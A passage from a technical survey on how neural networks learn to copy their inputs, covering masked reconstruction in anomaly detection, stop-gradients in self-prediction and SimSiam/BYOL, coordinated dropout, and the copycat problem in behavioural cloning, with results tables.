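| Input tokens | yes | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| Reference tokens | yes | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Reference tokens | no | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Nearby reference tokens only | no | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Nearby reference tokens, plus distant input tokens | no | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Removing the residual connection, with nothing else changed, raised detection by 10.1 points. Noise made little difference after that, since the full system still reached 98.3% without noise.

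In RLR, the input still affects the output through the queries, which set the weights of the mixture, although He and colleagues write that their design eliminates the possibility of a shortcut. The design does limit how much can get through. In the smallest window, 25 weights have to add up to 1, so the output of one attention head can vary in at most 24 directions, all set by reference tokens learned from normal samples. The part of the system that attends to distant input tokens can let more through. He and colleagues acknowledge that this part could still learn shortcuts, and the system worked best when the reference part counted twice as much. RLR also keeps the residual connection around the feedforward sub-layer, but this adds back only what has already passed through attention.

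### Dinomaly does without a mask

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Dinomaly*, left the paths open and relied mainly on noise and a less demanding loss. Their detector adds up the features from eight layers of a frozen vision transformer, passes the sum through a small network called the bottleneck, and reconstructs the features with eight ordinary transformer layers. Four changes separate it from a plain version of the same design:

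- Dropout in the bottleneck sets a fifth of the activations to zero during training.
- Linear attention replaces standard attention. It spreads its weights over the whole image and cannot easily concentrate on one position.
- The decoder reproduces the sums of two groups of four layers, not each layer separately.
- The loss reduces the gradient to a tenth for the features that the decoder already reconstructs well, which after a short warm-up means 90% of them.

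The detection scores for each change alone, on MVTec-AD and on VisA, a collection of 12 more complex products, were:

| Change to the plain version | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.41% | 95.81% |
| Dropout | 99.06% | 97.38% |
| Linear attention | 98.54% | 95.74% |
| Grouped targets | 98.35% | 96.39% |
| Looser loss | 99.03% | 96.93% |
| All four | 99.60% | 98.73% |

Dropout and the looser loss each help considerably on their own. Adding a neighbour mask to the complete system left its detection score at 99.60%, whether the mask hid one token or a 3 × 3 square. With standard attention instead of linear attention, the same masks changed the score by at most 0.04 points. Even a convolutional decoder, which can copy easily, reached 99.45%.

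Noise and a looser loss can therefore make a mask unnecessary, at least on this collection. The experiment does not show that either noise or a looser loss alone works as well as a mask alone, because Guo and colleagues did not add a mask to the plain version. Also, a system that already ranks 99.5% of pairs correctly has little room to improve, and a 3 × 3 mask covers only a small part of Dinomaly's 28 × 28 grid.

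It is not obvious why the looser loss works. Guo and colleagues argue that a decoder trained to match the frozen network closely at every point also learns to match it on defects. But the loss concentrates on the features that are hardest to reconstruct, where the two-weight formula predicts the most copying. The benefit may come from weakening the loss on the other 90% of features, where further training would mostly replace prediction with copying.

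The bottleneck receives the sum of all eight layers, so the decoder has to separate them again to reproduce each one. When the targets are the sums of two groups of layers, they are closer to that input. Guo and colleagues say that this grouping makes reconstruction too easy unless there is noise, and on MVTec-AD grouping helped only when combined with dropout.

They also prefer to call the problem over-generalisation. A decoder can reconstruct a scratch without copying any token, by continuing it from the parts on either side. The output at each position would then have zero derivative with respect to the input token at that position, and the scratch would still go undetected. AUROC cannot distinguish this from copying. A wide mask hinders both, which may be another reason hiding a single token did not help UniAD.

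Guo and colleagues' plain version, which had none of the four changes, also scored almost two points higher than the complete UniAD. Much of the progress since 2022 seems to come from better frozen networks. UniAD's detection score ranged from 92.2% to 96.5% depending on the frozen network, so comparisons between systems are weak evidence about measures against copying.

### Where the mask still matters

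Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, returned to neighbour masks and measured their effect more directly. They report the average anomaly score separately for normal and defective images. A good detector has a low score on normal images and a high one on defects. If both sets of scores have Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, then

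AUROC = Φ(Δ/(√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Copying lowers both averages, so it can improve the reconstruction of normal images and still reduce Δ.

Their detector, CER, uses standard attention with masks that widen from layer to layer. A second module helps it reconstruct normal images by giving every position a summary of the whole image, and a modified loss trains each image on its own hardest regions. The tests below used Uni-Medical, a collection of brain, liver and retina scans. The errors are in hundredths:

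| Version | Error on normal images | Error on abnormal images | Difference | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.76 | 11.91 | 3.15 | 87.69% |
| Without the summary | 9.41 | 12.50 | 3.10 | 86.53% |
| Without the modified loss | 8.59 | 11.71 | 3.12 | 87.43% |
| Without the mask | 7.42 | 9.64 | 2.22 | 84.08% |
| Without all three | 8.88 | 10.82 | 1.94 | 82.09% |

Removing the mask lowered the reconstruction error by 1.34 on normal images and by 2.27 on abnormal ones, but made detection 3.61 points worse. You et al. saw the same symptom during training.

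A very wide mask also failed. As the window grew, the reconstruction error on abnormal images rose at first. But at 25 × 25 tokens, attention had no useful context left, and the network reconstructed both normal and abnormal images better again. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections and feedforward sub-layers, which the mask does not affect. If the mask had blocked every path, hiding almost the whole image would have made reconstruction worse, so this result confirms that the residual path was open.

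The mask matters in CER but not in Dinomaly, probably because Dinomaly's linear attention and heavy dropout already discourage copying. CER uses standard attention, which can concentrate on a single position. The scans also leave more room for improvement than MVTec-AD. Dinomaly scored 84.9% on them, 2.7 points below CER with the same frozen network.

Dinomaly's successor closed part of that gap, again without a mask. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, kept the four changes and added one that addresses a different problem. What is normal for one product can be a defect in another, so the new version subtracts a summary of the whole image from every token before reconstruction. The detection scores for one network covering all categories are now:

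| System | Main measures against copying | MVTec-AD | VisA | Uni-Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2022) | queries, mask, noise | 96.5% | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| RLR (2024) | reference tokens, no residual connection around attention | 98.6% | 95.9% | not reported |
| Dinomaly (2024) | dropout, linear attention, looser loss | 99.6% | 98.7% | 84.9% |
| Dinomaly2 (2025) | the same | 99.9% | 99.3% | 86.7% |
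| CER (2026) | mask, with a separate route for normal content | 99.7% | 98.9% | 87.6% |

The noise-based Dinomaly2 leads on the two industrial collections, and the mask-based CER leads on the medical one. Dinomaly2's leading scores come from a version with a larger frozen network than CER's. With a frozen network of the same size, it scored 99.8% and 99.2% on the industrial collections. Guo and colleagues suggest that both of these collections may be close to saturation. On the harder Real-IAD, which shows 30 kinds of objects from five angles, Dinomaly2 scored 92.1%, against 89.3% for Dinomaly and 83.0% for UniAD.

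### Predicting the next time step

For data that arrive over time, a detector can predict the next value instead of reconstructing the current one. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems*, from October 2026, does this for cloud software. Its detector, LLMMAD, feeds performance measurements, event logs and records of calls between services into GPT-2, a small language model. The attention mask limits each step to information from that step and earlier ones. LLMMAD predicts the data one second ahead and raises an alarm when the error is large.

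For comparison, the same network was trained to output the current step, which is already in its input. Detection performance is measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected.

| Test system | Predicting the next step | Reconstructing the current step |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 0.929 | 0.878 |
| Train ticket sales | 0.907 | 0.820 |
| Cloud platform | 0.885 | 0.850 |

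The two versions had similar anomaly scores on normal data, but the predicting version scored much higher on faults. This is the pattern to expect if reconstruction misses faults by copying them. The similar scores on normal data also show that the change did not make normal data much harder to model.

The target is no longer in the input, but the previous value is, and the two may be nearly the same. Many measurements change little within a second, so repeating the latest value is a good prediction. The start of a fault would still cause a large error, but once the fault has lasted a few seconds, a network that repeats the latest value would predict the faulty values almost as well as one that copies the target.

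## Does a stop-gradient prevent a network from copying its own activations?

Some researchers train a network to predict its own hidden activations. If the output layer also receives those activations, it can learn to copy them. A stop-gradient does not prevent this, because it still lets the activation values through.

### Classifiers that predict their own hidden layer

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained image and text classifiers to predict their own activations as an auxiliary task. The idea came from neuroscience, where some researchers think the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. Premakumar and colleagues expected this training to make the networks' activations simpler, because simple activations are easier to predict.

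Let a be the n activations to predict and â the network's prediction. The total loss is

w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·‖â − a‖²,

where L_c is the classification loss, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. Both â and a depend on the network's weights, and there is no stop-gradient. Training can therefore lower the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activations.

| Task | Network | Activations to predict | Values of w_s |
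|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | one hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer of 2,000 units | extra layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | word embeddings and one hidden layer of 128 units | hidden layer | 100, 500 |

Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and measured its complexity in two ways. The first was the standard deviation of the final layer's weights, which is smaller when more weights are close to zero. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which describes how sharply the loss rises around the trained solution. The share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^RLCT, so a low RLCT means that many changes to the weights barely raise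 the loss. Before measuring, they removed the extra outputs so that all the networks had the same structure.

Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The RLCT generally fell further as w_s increased, and so did the spread of the weights on MNIST and IMDB, but not on CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy improved slightly on IMDB and otherwise changed little, except in the MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units, which failed to learn the digits properly when w_s was 20 or 50.

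The RLCT figures are estimates from random sampling around each solution. Premakumar and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by judging the shape of its loss curves, and they acknowledge that its acceptance rate, a common check on such methods, was fairly low. The consistent direction of the results is therefore better evidence than the exact values.

### Why doesn't the output layer become the identity?

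In the MNIST networks, the final layer receives the activations a and outputs the prediction â = Wa + b. Setting W = I and b = 0 gives a perfect prediction. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' post on LessWrong, reports that the layer moves towards the identity but usually settles elsewhere, since W − I does not approach zero during training.

One reader found this puzzling because the self-prediction outputs have their own weights, so setting those weights to the identity would not worsen classification. The researchers replied that gradient descent finds local optima, that the gradient does not point directly at the identity, and that training has to balance the two losses.

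The reader's objection seems right. For any given set of activations, the self-prediction loss is quadratic in W and b, so every local optimum is global. The classification loss does not involve these weights and can influence them only by changing the activations.

A more likely explanation is that a linear layer learns to copy only along directions in which its inputs vary. Suppose the activations of 512 units vary along 50 directions, and the weights start at random with the usual variance of 1/(3 × 512). Once the layer has learned to copy every pattern of activations that occurs, the squared distance between W and I is still about 90% of its starting value. W − I can therefore stay far from zero in a network that copies perfectly. The prediction error, as a share of the variance of the activations, would be a better measure of copying. Another reader pointed out that the paper reports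 classification accuracy but not self-prediction accuracy.

### Copying or shrinking

In another comment, a reader suggested that the network might not be modelling itself. Training could make the activations so small that the output layer could always predict zero with little error. The auxiliary loss would then be an indirect form of activation regularisation, which usually penalises ‖a‖² directly.

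The researchers agreed there is a resemblance. Their loss equals ‖(W − I)a + b‖², which penalises large activations more strongly the further W is from the identity. They argued that the real dynamics are more complex, because W and the activations change together and the gradient depends on how the activations vary with one another.

A single unit is enough to show both outcomes. Let its activation be a = v·x, where x has mean zero and variance 1, and let the prediction be w·a. The average loss is

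(1 − w)²v².

Training can reduce this to zero by copying (w = 1) or by shrinking the activation (v = 0). If the steps are very small, v² and (1 − w)² fall at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Starting from w = 0 and v = 2, training ends with an exact copy and v = 1.73. Starting from w = 0 and v = 0.5, it ends with v = 0 and w = 0.13, so the activation vanishes before the layer has learned to copy it.

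In a full network, the classification loss would keep useful activations from vanishing. But if larger layers behave similarly, the auxiliary loss would remove weak patterns of activity and copy the strong ones. That could simplify a network without teaching it anything about how its activations relate to each other. It might also explain the failures at high w_s, although Premakumar and colleagues say only that the auxiliary task probably interfered with the main one.

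The narrower weights do not rule out that the activations shrank. With smaller activations, the output weights would eventually have to grow to produce the same class scores, but they would also receive a smaller gradient, so they may have grown less by the time training stopped.

The reader who noted the missing self-prediction accuracy also proposed that self-prediction prevents overfitting by using up spare capacity. This could be true only while the network does not copy. Once the copy is complete, the auxiliary loss has no effect on the hidden layer, as in the example with F2, so any simplification must come from earlier in training or from activity that the output layer has not yet learned to copy.

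### Four versions of the loss

The designer can place stop-gradients on this loss in several ways or change the output layer instead. The prediction error is e = (W − I)a + b. The gradient for W is 2eaᵀ in all four designs below, except that the last design keeps the diagonal of W at zero. The designs differ mainly in the gradient that reaches the activations and, through them, the rest of the network. The last two columns show where training ends for the single unit, starting from w = 0.

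| Design | Gradient for the activations | Result if v starts at 0.5 | Result if v starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop-gradient | 2(W − I)ᵀe | w = 0.13, v = 0 | w = 1, v = 1.73 |
| Stop-gradient on the target | 2Wᵀe | w = 1, v = 1.12 | w = 1, v = 2.24 |
| Stop-gradient on the target and on the output layer's input | 0 | w = 1, v = 0.5 | w = 1, v = 2 |
| Zero diagonal in W, no stop-gradient | 2(W − I)ᵀe | w = 0, v = 0 | w = 0, v = 0 |

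In the first three designs, setting W = I and b = 0 makes the error zero for every a. All the gradients are then zero too, so once the network copies its activations exactly, this error no longer changes the weights.

**Without a stop-gradient**, copying competes with shrinking, and the starting point decides which happens first.

**A stop-gradient on the target** removes the direct pressure on the activation to shrink. The activation then gets a gradient only as an input to the prediction. While w is between 0 and 1, the prediction is too small, so training increases both w and the activation. In the example that starts at 0.5, the network with this stop-gradient learns to copy the activation exactly instead of shrinking it toward zero.

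With stop-gradients on both sides, training the output layer is an ordinary regression from a to a. If the activations vary in every direction, the identity is the only optimum, so the layer still learns to copy. The auxiliary loss also has no influence on the hidden layer, which trains exactly as it would without the extra outputs, so any benefit they might have had is lost.

**A zero diagonal** prevents the direct copy, as in EASE. A lone unit has no other unit to predict it, so the loss only penalizes its size. With two units of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the best weight from each to the other is 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.64 per unit. Without a stop-gradient, training can lower this error by making the units more alike. When they are identical, each predicts the other perfectly, so the layer again reproduces its activations without error. Training cannot create duplicates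 this way in EASE, because the data are fixed.

A stop-gradient can also mislead a designer who tests for copying. With a stop-gradient on the output layer's input, automatic differentiation gives a derivative of zero for the prediction with respect to the activations, even if the layer copies them. The test therefore has to change the activations themselves. Raising an activation by 1 and running the output layer again changes the corresponding prediction by the diagonal weight, which is 1 for a copy.

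### The experiment that would decide

An experiment should compare self-prediction with activation regularisation on the same classifiers, adjusting the penalties until the activations are equally large. A fair penalty would apply to each unit's variation around its average as well as to the size of its activations, because the output layer can predict any constant using the bias b alone. If both methods lower the two complexity measures equally, self-prediction adds nothing beyond smaller activations.

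A zero-diagonal version would show whether predicting each activation from the others has an effect of its own. The version with stop-gradients on both sides would be a check, since its classifier should match the baseline. For every version, the researchers would need to report the self-prediction error relative to the variance of the activations, and how much each prediction changes when the activation it predicts changes.

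In the forum discussion, the researchers said they planned to make the comparison with activation regularisation and report back, but they do not appear to have published a result by December 2026. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeats the hypothesis that a network learns to simplify itself as it learns to predict itself, but then examines whether such networks are better at predicting other agents. AE Studio's *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, a summary by the company that funded the research, says the study did not test performance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

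*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a different target. It trains a network to predict how its function would change if someone altered part of its internal structure. That effect is not among the network's current activations, so copying them would not solve the task.

### Coordinated dropout

Blocking gradients can help against copying if the designer also hides the input. *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data* (Keshtkaran and Pandarinath, 2019) combines the two in a method called coordinated dropout. The paper applies the method to LFADS, an autoencoder that receives the spikes of many neurons and estimates each neuron's underlying firing rate, which the spikes reflect only noisily.

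To test how often LFADS copied its input, 200 models with randomly chosen settings were trained on simulated spikes from 50 neurons with known firing rates. Some models reconstructed the spikes extremely well but estimated the rates very badly, because they had learned to copy the spike times from input to output. Measuring the loss on held-out trials, the usual check, did not reveal the problem, because a model can copy those trials too.

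Coordinated dropout changes each training step as follows:

1. Set a random share of the input values to zero.
2. Run the network and compare its outputs with the original values.
3. Block the gradient at every output whose input was visible, so only the hidden values affect training.

Preventing copying requires both hiding some inputs and blocking the gradient at some outputs. If every input is visible, the loss still rewards copying at the outputs where the gradient isn't blocked. Hiding inputs without blocking gradients is ordinary denoising, which rewards copying the visible values. Doing both gives the same loss as full emphasis in Steck's recommenders.

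Keshtkaran and Pandarinath demonstrated coordinated dropout on a linear autoencoder. They generated 40 values from 5 hidden factors, added noise of variance 1 to each, and trained a 40 × 40 weight matrix on 1,000 examples. Without coordinated dropout, the matrix became the identity. The loss on the noisy data was very low, even for new examples, but the output contained all of the noise. When coordinated dropout left 80% of the inputs visible at each step, the loss on the noisy data was much higher, but the error against the clean values was far lower.

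The gradient for the weight from input i to output i is proportional to input i, which is zero whenever output i counts toward the loss. These diagonal weights therefore never change, and the network has to predict each value from the other 39. In this setup, a copy has an average squared error of 1 per clean value, while the best linear prediction from the other values has an error of about 0.14.

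As with full emphasis, the designer still has to set the diagonal weights to zero, because they keep their random starting values. A diagonal weight of 0.1 or −0.1 would add about 0.06 to the error on average once the network receives all its inputs. A deep network has no single diagonal to set to zero, so it can still copy its inputs even though coordinated dropout removes the reward for doing so.

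Even so, it worked well on LFADS. When Keshtkaran and Pandarinath trained another 200 models on the simulated neurons, with 70% of the inputs visible, models with a low loss on held-out trials now also estimated firing rates accurately. They also tried holding out a fixed 20% of individual values from training and measuring the loss on those. This detected copying too, but was less reliable for choosing among the best models.

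A trustworthy loss made it possible to search for good settings automatically. The test used recordings from 150 neurons in the motor areas of a monkey's brain while it reached for targets, and the estimated firing rates were used to predict its hand's speed and direction. With all 2,296 trials, automatically chosen settings did about as well as fixed ones. With fewer trials, the fixed settings did much worse, but predictions with the chosen settings stayed accurate even with a tenth of the data. The search also adjusted the learning rate and several penalties, so the experiment does not show how much coordinated dropout would contribute alone.

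The method can also hide too much of the data. If there are few neurons and their activity depends on many underlying factors, the visible values may not be enough to predict the rest. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath warn that the network might then miss part of the real structure.

### Collapse in BYOL and SimSiam

Stop-gradients are best known from methods that learn image features without labels, which are at risk of collapse. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) proposed a simple method of this kind, called SimSiam. It makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and runs both through the same encoder. A small network called the predictor then predicts the second representation from the first. SimSiam repeats this with the roles reversed and averages the two losses.

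The predictor receives the representation of one version of an image and has to match the representation of the other, so copying its input does not generally give a perfect prediction. But if the encoder gives every image the same representation, the prediction is always perfect. SimSiam puts a stop-gradient on the target to keep training away from this solution.

The single unit can show why this helps. Let the encoder output v·x for one version and v·x′ for the other, where x and x′ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With a predictor weight w, the average loss is

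v²(w² − 1.6w + 1).

This is never below 0.36v², so without a stop-gradient, training keeps shrinking v towards zero. With a stop-gradient on the target, w settles at 0.8, and v rises to 0.94 if it starts at 0.5. If the correlation were 1, the two versions would be identical and w would settle at 1, which is the copy in the self-prediction example. The stop-gradient prevents collapse in both cases, but the predictor learns to copy only when its input already contains the target.

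SimSiam compares only the directions of its representations, so it collapses to a single direction and not to zero. Chen and He trained it on ImageNet with and without the stop-gradient, then measured how well a linear classifier could use the features:

| Version of SimSiam | Accuracy | Did it collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | 67.7% | no |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% | yes |
| With stop-gradient, no predictor | 0.1% | yes |
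| With stop-gradient, predictor fixed at its random start | 1.5% | no, but training did not converge |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.1%. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the outputs stopped varying between images. Both runs used the same architecture, so the architecture alone was not enough to prevent collapse.

The third row shows that another part of the loss can cancel the effect of a stop-gradient. Without a predictor, one half of the loss moves only the first representation towards the second, and the other half moves only the second towards the first. Together they give exactly half the gradient of the loss without stop-gradients, so training follows the same path towards collapse, but more slowly.

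Which side has the stop-gradient also matters. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) chooses the side separately for each case. Reversing this choice made SimSiam collapse to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance for ten classes. Choosing the side at random worked about as well as the original method. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) also describes a mirrored version of SimSiam that collapses.

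SimSiam is a simpler form of BYOL, which *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) had introduced a few months earlier. BYOL uses a separate target network whose weights receive no gradient. After each step, these weights move towards the main network's weights, at first by 0.4% of the difference. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet after much longer training.

Grill and colleagues got the idea for BYOL from an experiment with a target network whose random weights were fixed. The target's own features gave an accuracy of only 1.4%, but a network trained to predict them reached 18.8%. A fixed target cannot collapse during training, but it also cannot improve, so BYOL uses a target that changes slowly. This makes collapse possible again, although Grill and colleagues never observed it in their experiments with the full method.

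### What the stop-gradient guarantees

Chen and He left open why SimSiam avoids collapse. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this with proofs. In linear networks with weight decay, training without a stop-gradient or moving average always ends in collapse. With either, solutions that have not collapsed can be stable, and training that starts close enough to a stable solution will settle there. The paper also proves that these methods do not, in general, minimise any smooth function, so a designer cannot predict the result by finding the minimum of a loss.

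Training may not reach a stable solution even when one exists. In 10,000 simulated runs of a small linear model, collapse was avoided in 82.0% of runs with a stop-gradient and 92.8% of runs with a moving average. The rest collapsed to zero. In a larger video classification experiment, accuracy with the stop-gradient rose at first and fell late in training, while accuracy with the moving average levelled off.

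Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, observed a similar difference on MNIST. They trained one network to represent images and another to represent labels, so that each image's representation would match its label's. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept improving, because the representations of different labels drifted together. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the label representations stayed apart, though the loss remained higher. Yao and colleagues compared only one run of each kind, and they note that rare collapses remain possible, especially in long training.

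A stop-gradient leaves the loss unchanged for any given weights and affects only the updates. If a weight influences a loss term only through a stopped value, that term cannot change the weight, but a weight that also influences the term by another route can still change. In SimSiam, the same encoder processes both versions of the image, so the weights that produce the stopped target still change through the prediction. A stop-gradient also does not alter the values flowing forward, so it does not limit how much of a target the output can copy.

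## When does copying return by another route?

Even when no path leads from an input to its own output, the network can still copy the input's information if other inputs contain it.

### A near-duplicate among the other inputs

When output i cannot depend on input i, its squared error is lowest when it equals the average value of xᵢ given all the other inputs. If one of those inputs is almost identical to xᵢ, that average is also close to xᵢ, so the best predictor under this constraint copies the duplicate.

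In the two-weight example with s² = 0.25 and the connection from c removed, the network predicts c from z alone, so a thermometer that drifts by 10° produces a gap of 10°. If a data logger stores the same thermometer's reading with an independent error of variance 0.01, and the logged value is also an input, the formula a = s²/(s² + ν) gives that input a weight of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The logged value drifts with the thermometer, so the gap shrinks to 0.4°.

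The leak test would miss this because it changes c and holds every other input fixed. Heating the thermometer itself would reveal the copy, since both values would rise together.

Averaging several poor duplicates can also produce a good one. If ten inputs each equal c plus independent noise of variance 0.25, the noise in their average has a variance of only 0.025, and the network gives that average a weight of 0.91. Masking one of the ten lowers the weight only to 0.90, while masking nine lowers it to 0.5. This is why the masks in anomaly detection had to cover neighbouring tokens, and why blind spots had to be larger when pixels shared their noise.

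### Repeating the previous action

The best-studied case comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy, a network that chooses the next action of a robot or car from its sensor readings. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind, trains the policy to output a recorded expert's action at every step. The policy does not receive the current action, which is its target, but the previous action nearly duplicates it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used 100 hours of simulated driving for training, and the squared change in steering and acceleration between steps was below 0.001 in 68.8% of cases.

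Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action differs from the recorded driving only at the step where the light changes. When the same policy controls the car, it never drives off, because its own previous action was to brake. They call this the copycat problem.

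Testing on unseen recordings does not expose it, because the expert supplies the previous action there as well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, added the previous action to the inputs of policies for two control tasks and three video games. In Pong, the error on held-out recordings fell, but so did the policy's score when it played. They also cite another team's experiment, in which a policy learned to drive in a realistic video game with or without the car's past positions:

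| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

### Two observations reveal the last action

Leaving past actions out of the input is not enough to prevent copying. A policy often needs earlier observations, since a single camera frame does not show how fast anything is moving. But two successive frames of a car speeding up also show that the driver pressed the accelerator, so the policy can infer that action and copy it.

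Wen and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots, using only the joint positions from two successive steps. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the network predicted the policy's actions with less error than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error was one-eighth as large. The policies therefore followed their own past actions more closely than the expert followed its own. Some policies for the HalfCheetah robot never started to move.

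The earlier observation contains both the velocity that the policy needs and the action that it should not copy, so masking that observation would remove both. Wen and colleagues instead put a penalty on the network's hidden representation:

1. An encoder turns the two observations into a representation e.
2. A decoder predicts the current action aₜ from e.
3. An adversary, which is a separate network, tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ.

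The adversary learns to lower its error, while the encoder learns to raise the adversary's error and lower the decoder's. The adversary receives aₜ because successive actions are usually similar. If it didn't receive aₜ, the encoder would have to remove information about aₜ₋₁ that the decoder needs to predict aₜ. The method also has an information bottleneck, which adds noise to e and penalises the total information e carries.

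| Average reward | One observation | Two observations | Two, with bottleneck only | Two, with bottleneck and adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2030 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1260 | 1250 | 1336 |

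On Ant and HalfCheetah, most of the improvement came from the bottleneck, which works without anyone specifying which information is harmful. The adversary added much more on Hopper. Neither helped much on Humanoid, where copying is probably not the main difficulty.

For Hopper, the adversary alone removed nearly all the excess information about the previous action. A network given both e and aₜ could recover aₜ₋₁ no better than one given only aₜ. The error in predicting the expert's next action rose more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. The reward also rose, from 293 to 683, so choosing the policy with the lower prediction error would have meant choosing the worse one.

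### Predicting the change in action

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not yet help much with camera images. Chuang and colleagues designed a two-stream method for camera images. The memory stream receives the current frame and six earlier ones, and learns to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Repeating the last action means predicting no change, which is wrong whenever the expert reacts to something. The policy stream receives the current frame and the memory stream's features, and predicts aₜ. A stop-gradient between the streams prevents the policy's loss from training the memory stream to store the previous action.

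They tested the policies in dense simulated traffic on 25 routes in four kinds of weather:

| Policy | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 |
| All frames | 34.1 |
| All frames, with random dropout of past frames | 35.6 |
| Wen and colleagues' adversary | 31.2 |
| Two streams | 52.0 |
| Two streams, without the stop-gradient | 45.0 |

The two-stream network of Chuang and colleagues may still copy the previous action, although they describe it as free of the copying path by design. Its memory features come from past frames, and the training target only removes the reward for storing the previous action. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the features will exclude it. To measure how much copying remained, they replaced every past frame with the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary policy switched from driving to stopping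 in 40.88% of cases, and the two-stream policy in 16.18%.

The car completed 47.0 drives when the memory stream learned to predict the previous action, compared with 41.3 when the stream learned to predict the current action. This result does not fit their explanation well, because features trained to hold the previous action should have made copying worse. Some of the benefit may therefore come from separating the streams, though each version had only a few training runs and the results varied by several drives.

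### A penalty on leaked actions

Seo, Hwang and colleagues formally defined leakage in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023). A policy has no harmful leakage if its action is independent of the expert's previous action, given the expert's current action. For example, an expert might accelerate at two moments, once just after braking and once when already accelerating. A copycat policy violates the condition because it brakes at the first moment and accelerates at the second, whereas a policy that always matches the expert's current action satisfies the condition.

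Their method, PALR, adds a penalty equal to α times a measure of this dependence. The measure compares pairs of examples to see whether similar previous actions go with similar representations beyond what the current actions explain. It is zero only if the condition holds, and a formula estimates it directly from a batch of examples, so PALR needs no adversary. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The robot policies received two observations, and the driving policy received three.

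| Task | Ordinary cloning | Chuang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.5 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| Walker2d | 53.0 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.1 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Ant | 56.3 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Driving in a lane | 52.5 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

Seo and colleagues also tested the four robots with four observations. PALR had the highest average in all nine settings, and its lead was clear in seven. The two-stream method did worse than ordinary cloning in all nine, including the driving task, although it had performed best in Chuang and colleagues' own driving tests. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the method not penalizing the dependence directly. Their driving policies also used image features from a frozen network, which may not suit the two-stream design.

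The penalty weight α is hard to choose. Raising α from 1 to 1,000,000 steadily reduced the dependence, but the value with the least dependence did not give the best score. Seo and colleagues chose α by running the policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recordings cannot do.

### Robot policies with long histories

Many recent robot policies generate a sequence of actions with a diffusion model. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that these policies depend too little on past actions. They measured how well the previous action predicts the current one, both for policies and for human demonstrators. Older policies, trained by regression, depended on past actions more than the demonstrators did, while diffusion policies depended on them far less.

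Removing information about past actions would make this worse, so Torne and colleagues trained the policy to predict its past actions as an auxiliary output. On four real tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops, it succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy with history but no auxiliary output almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

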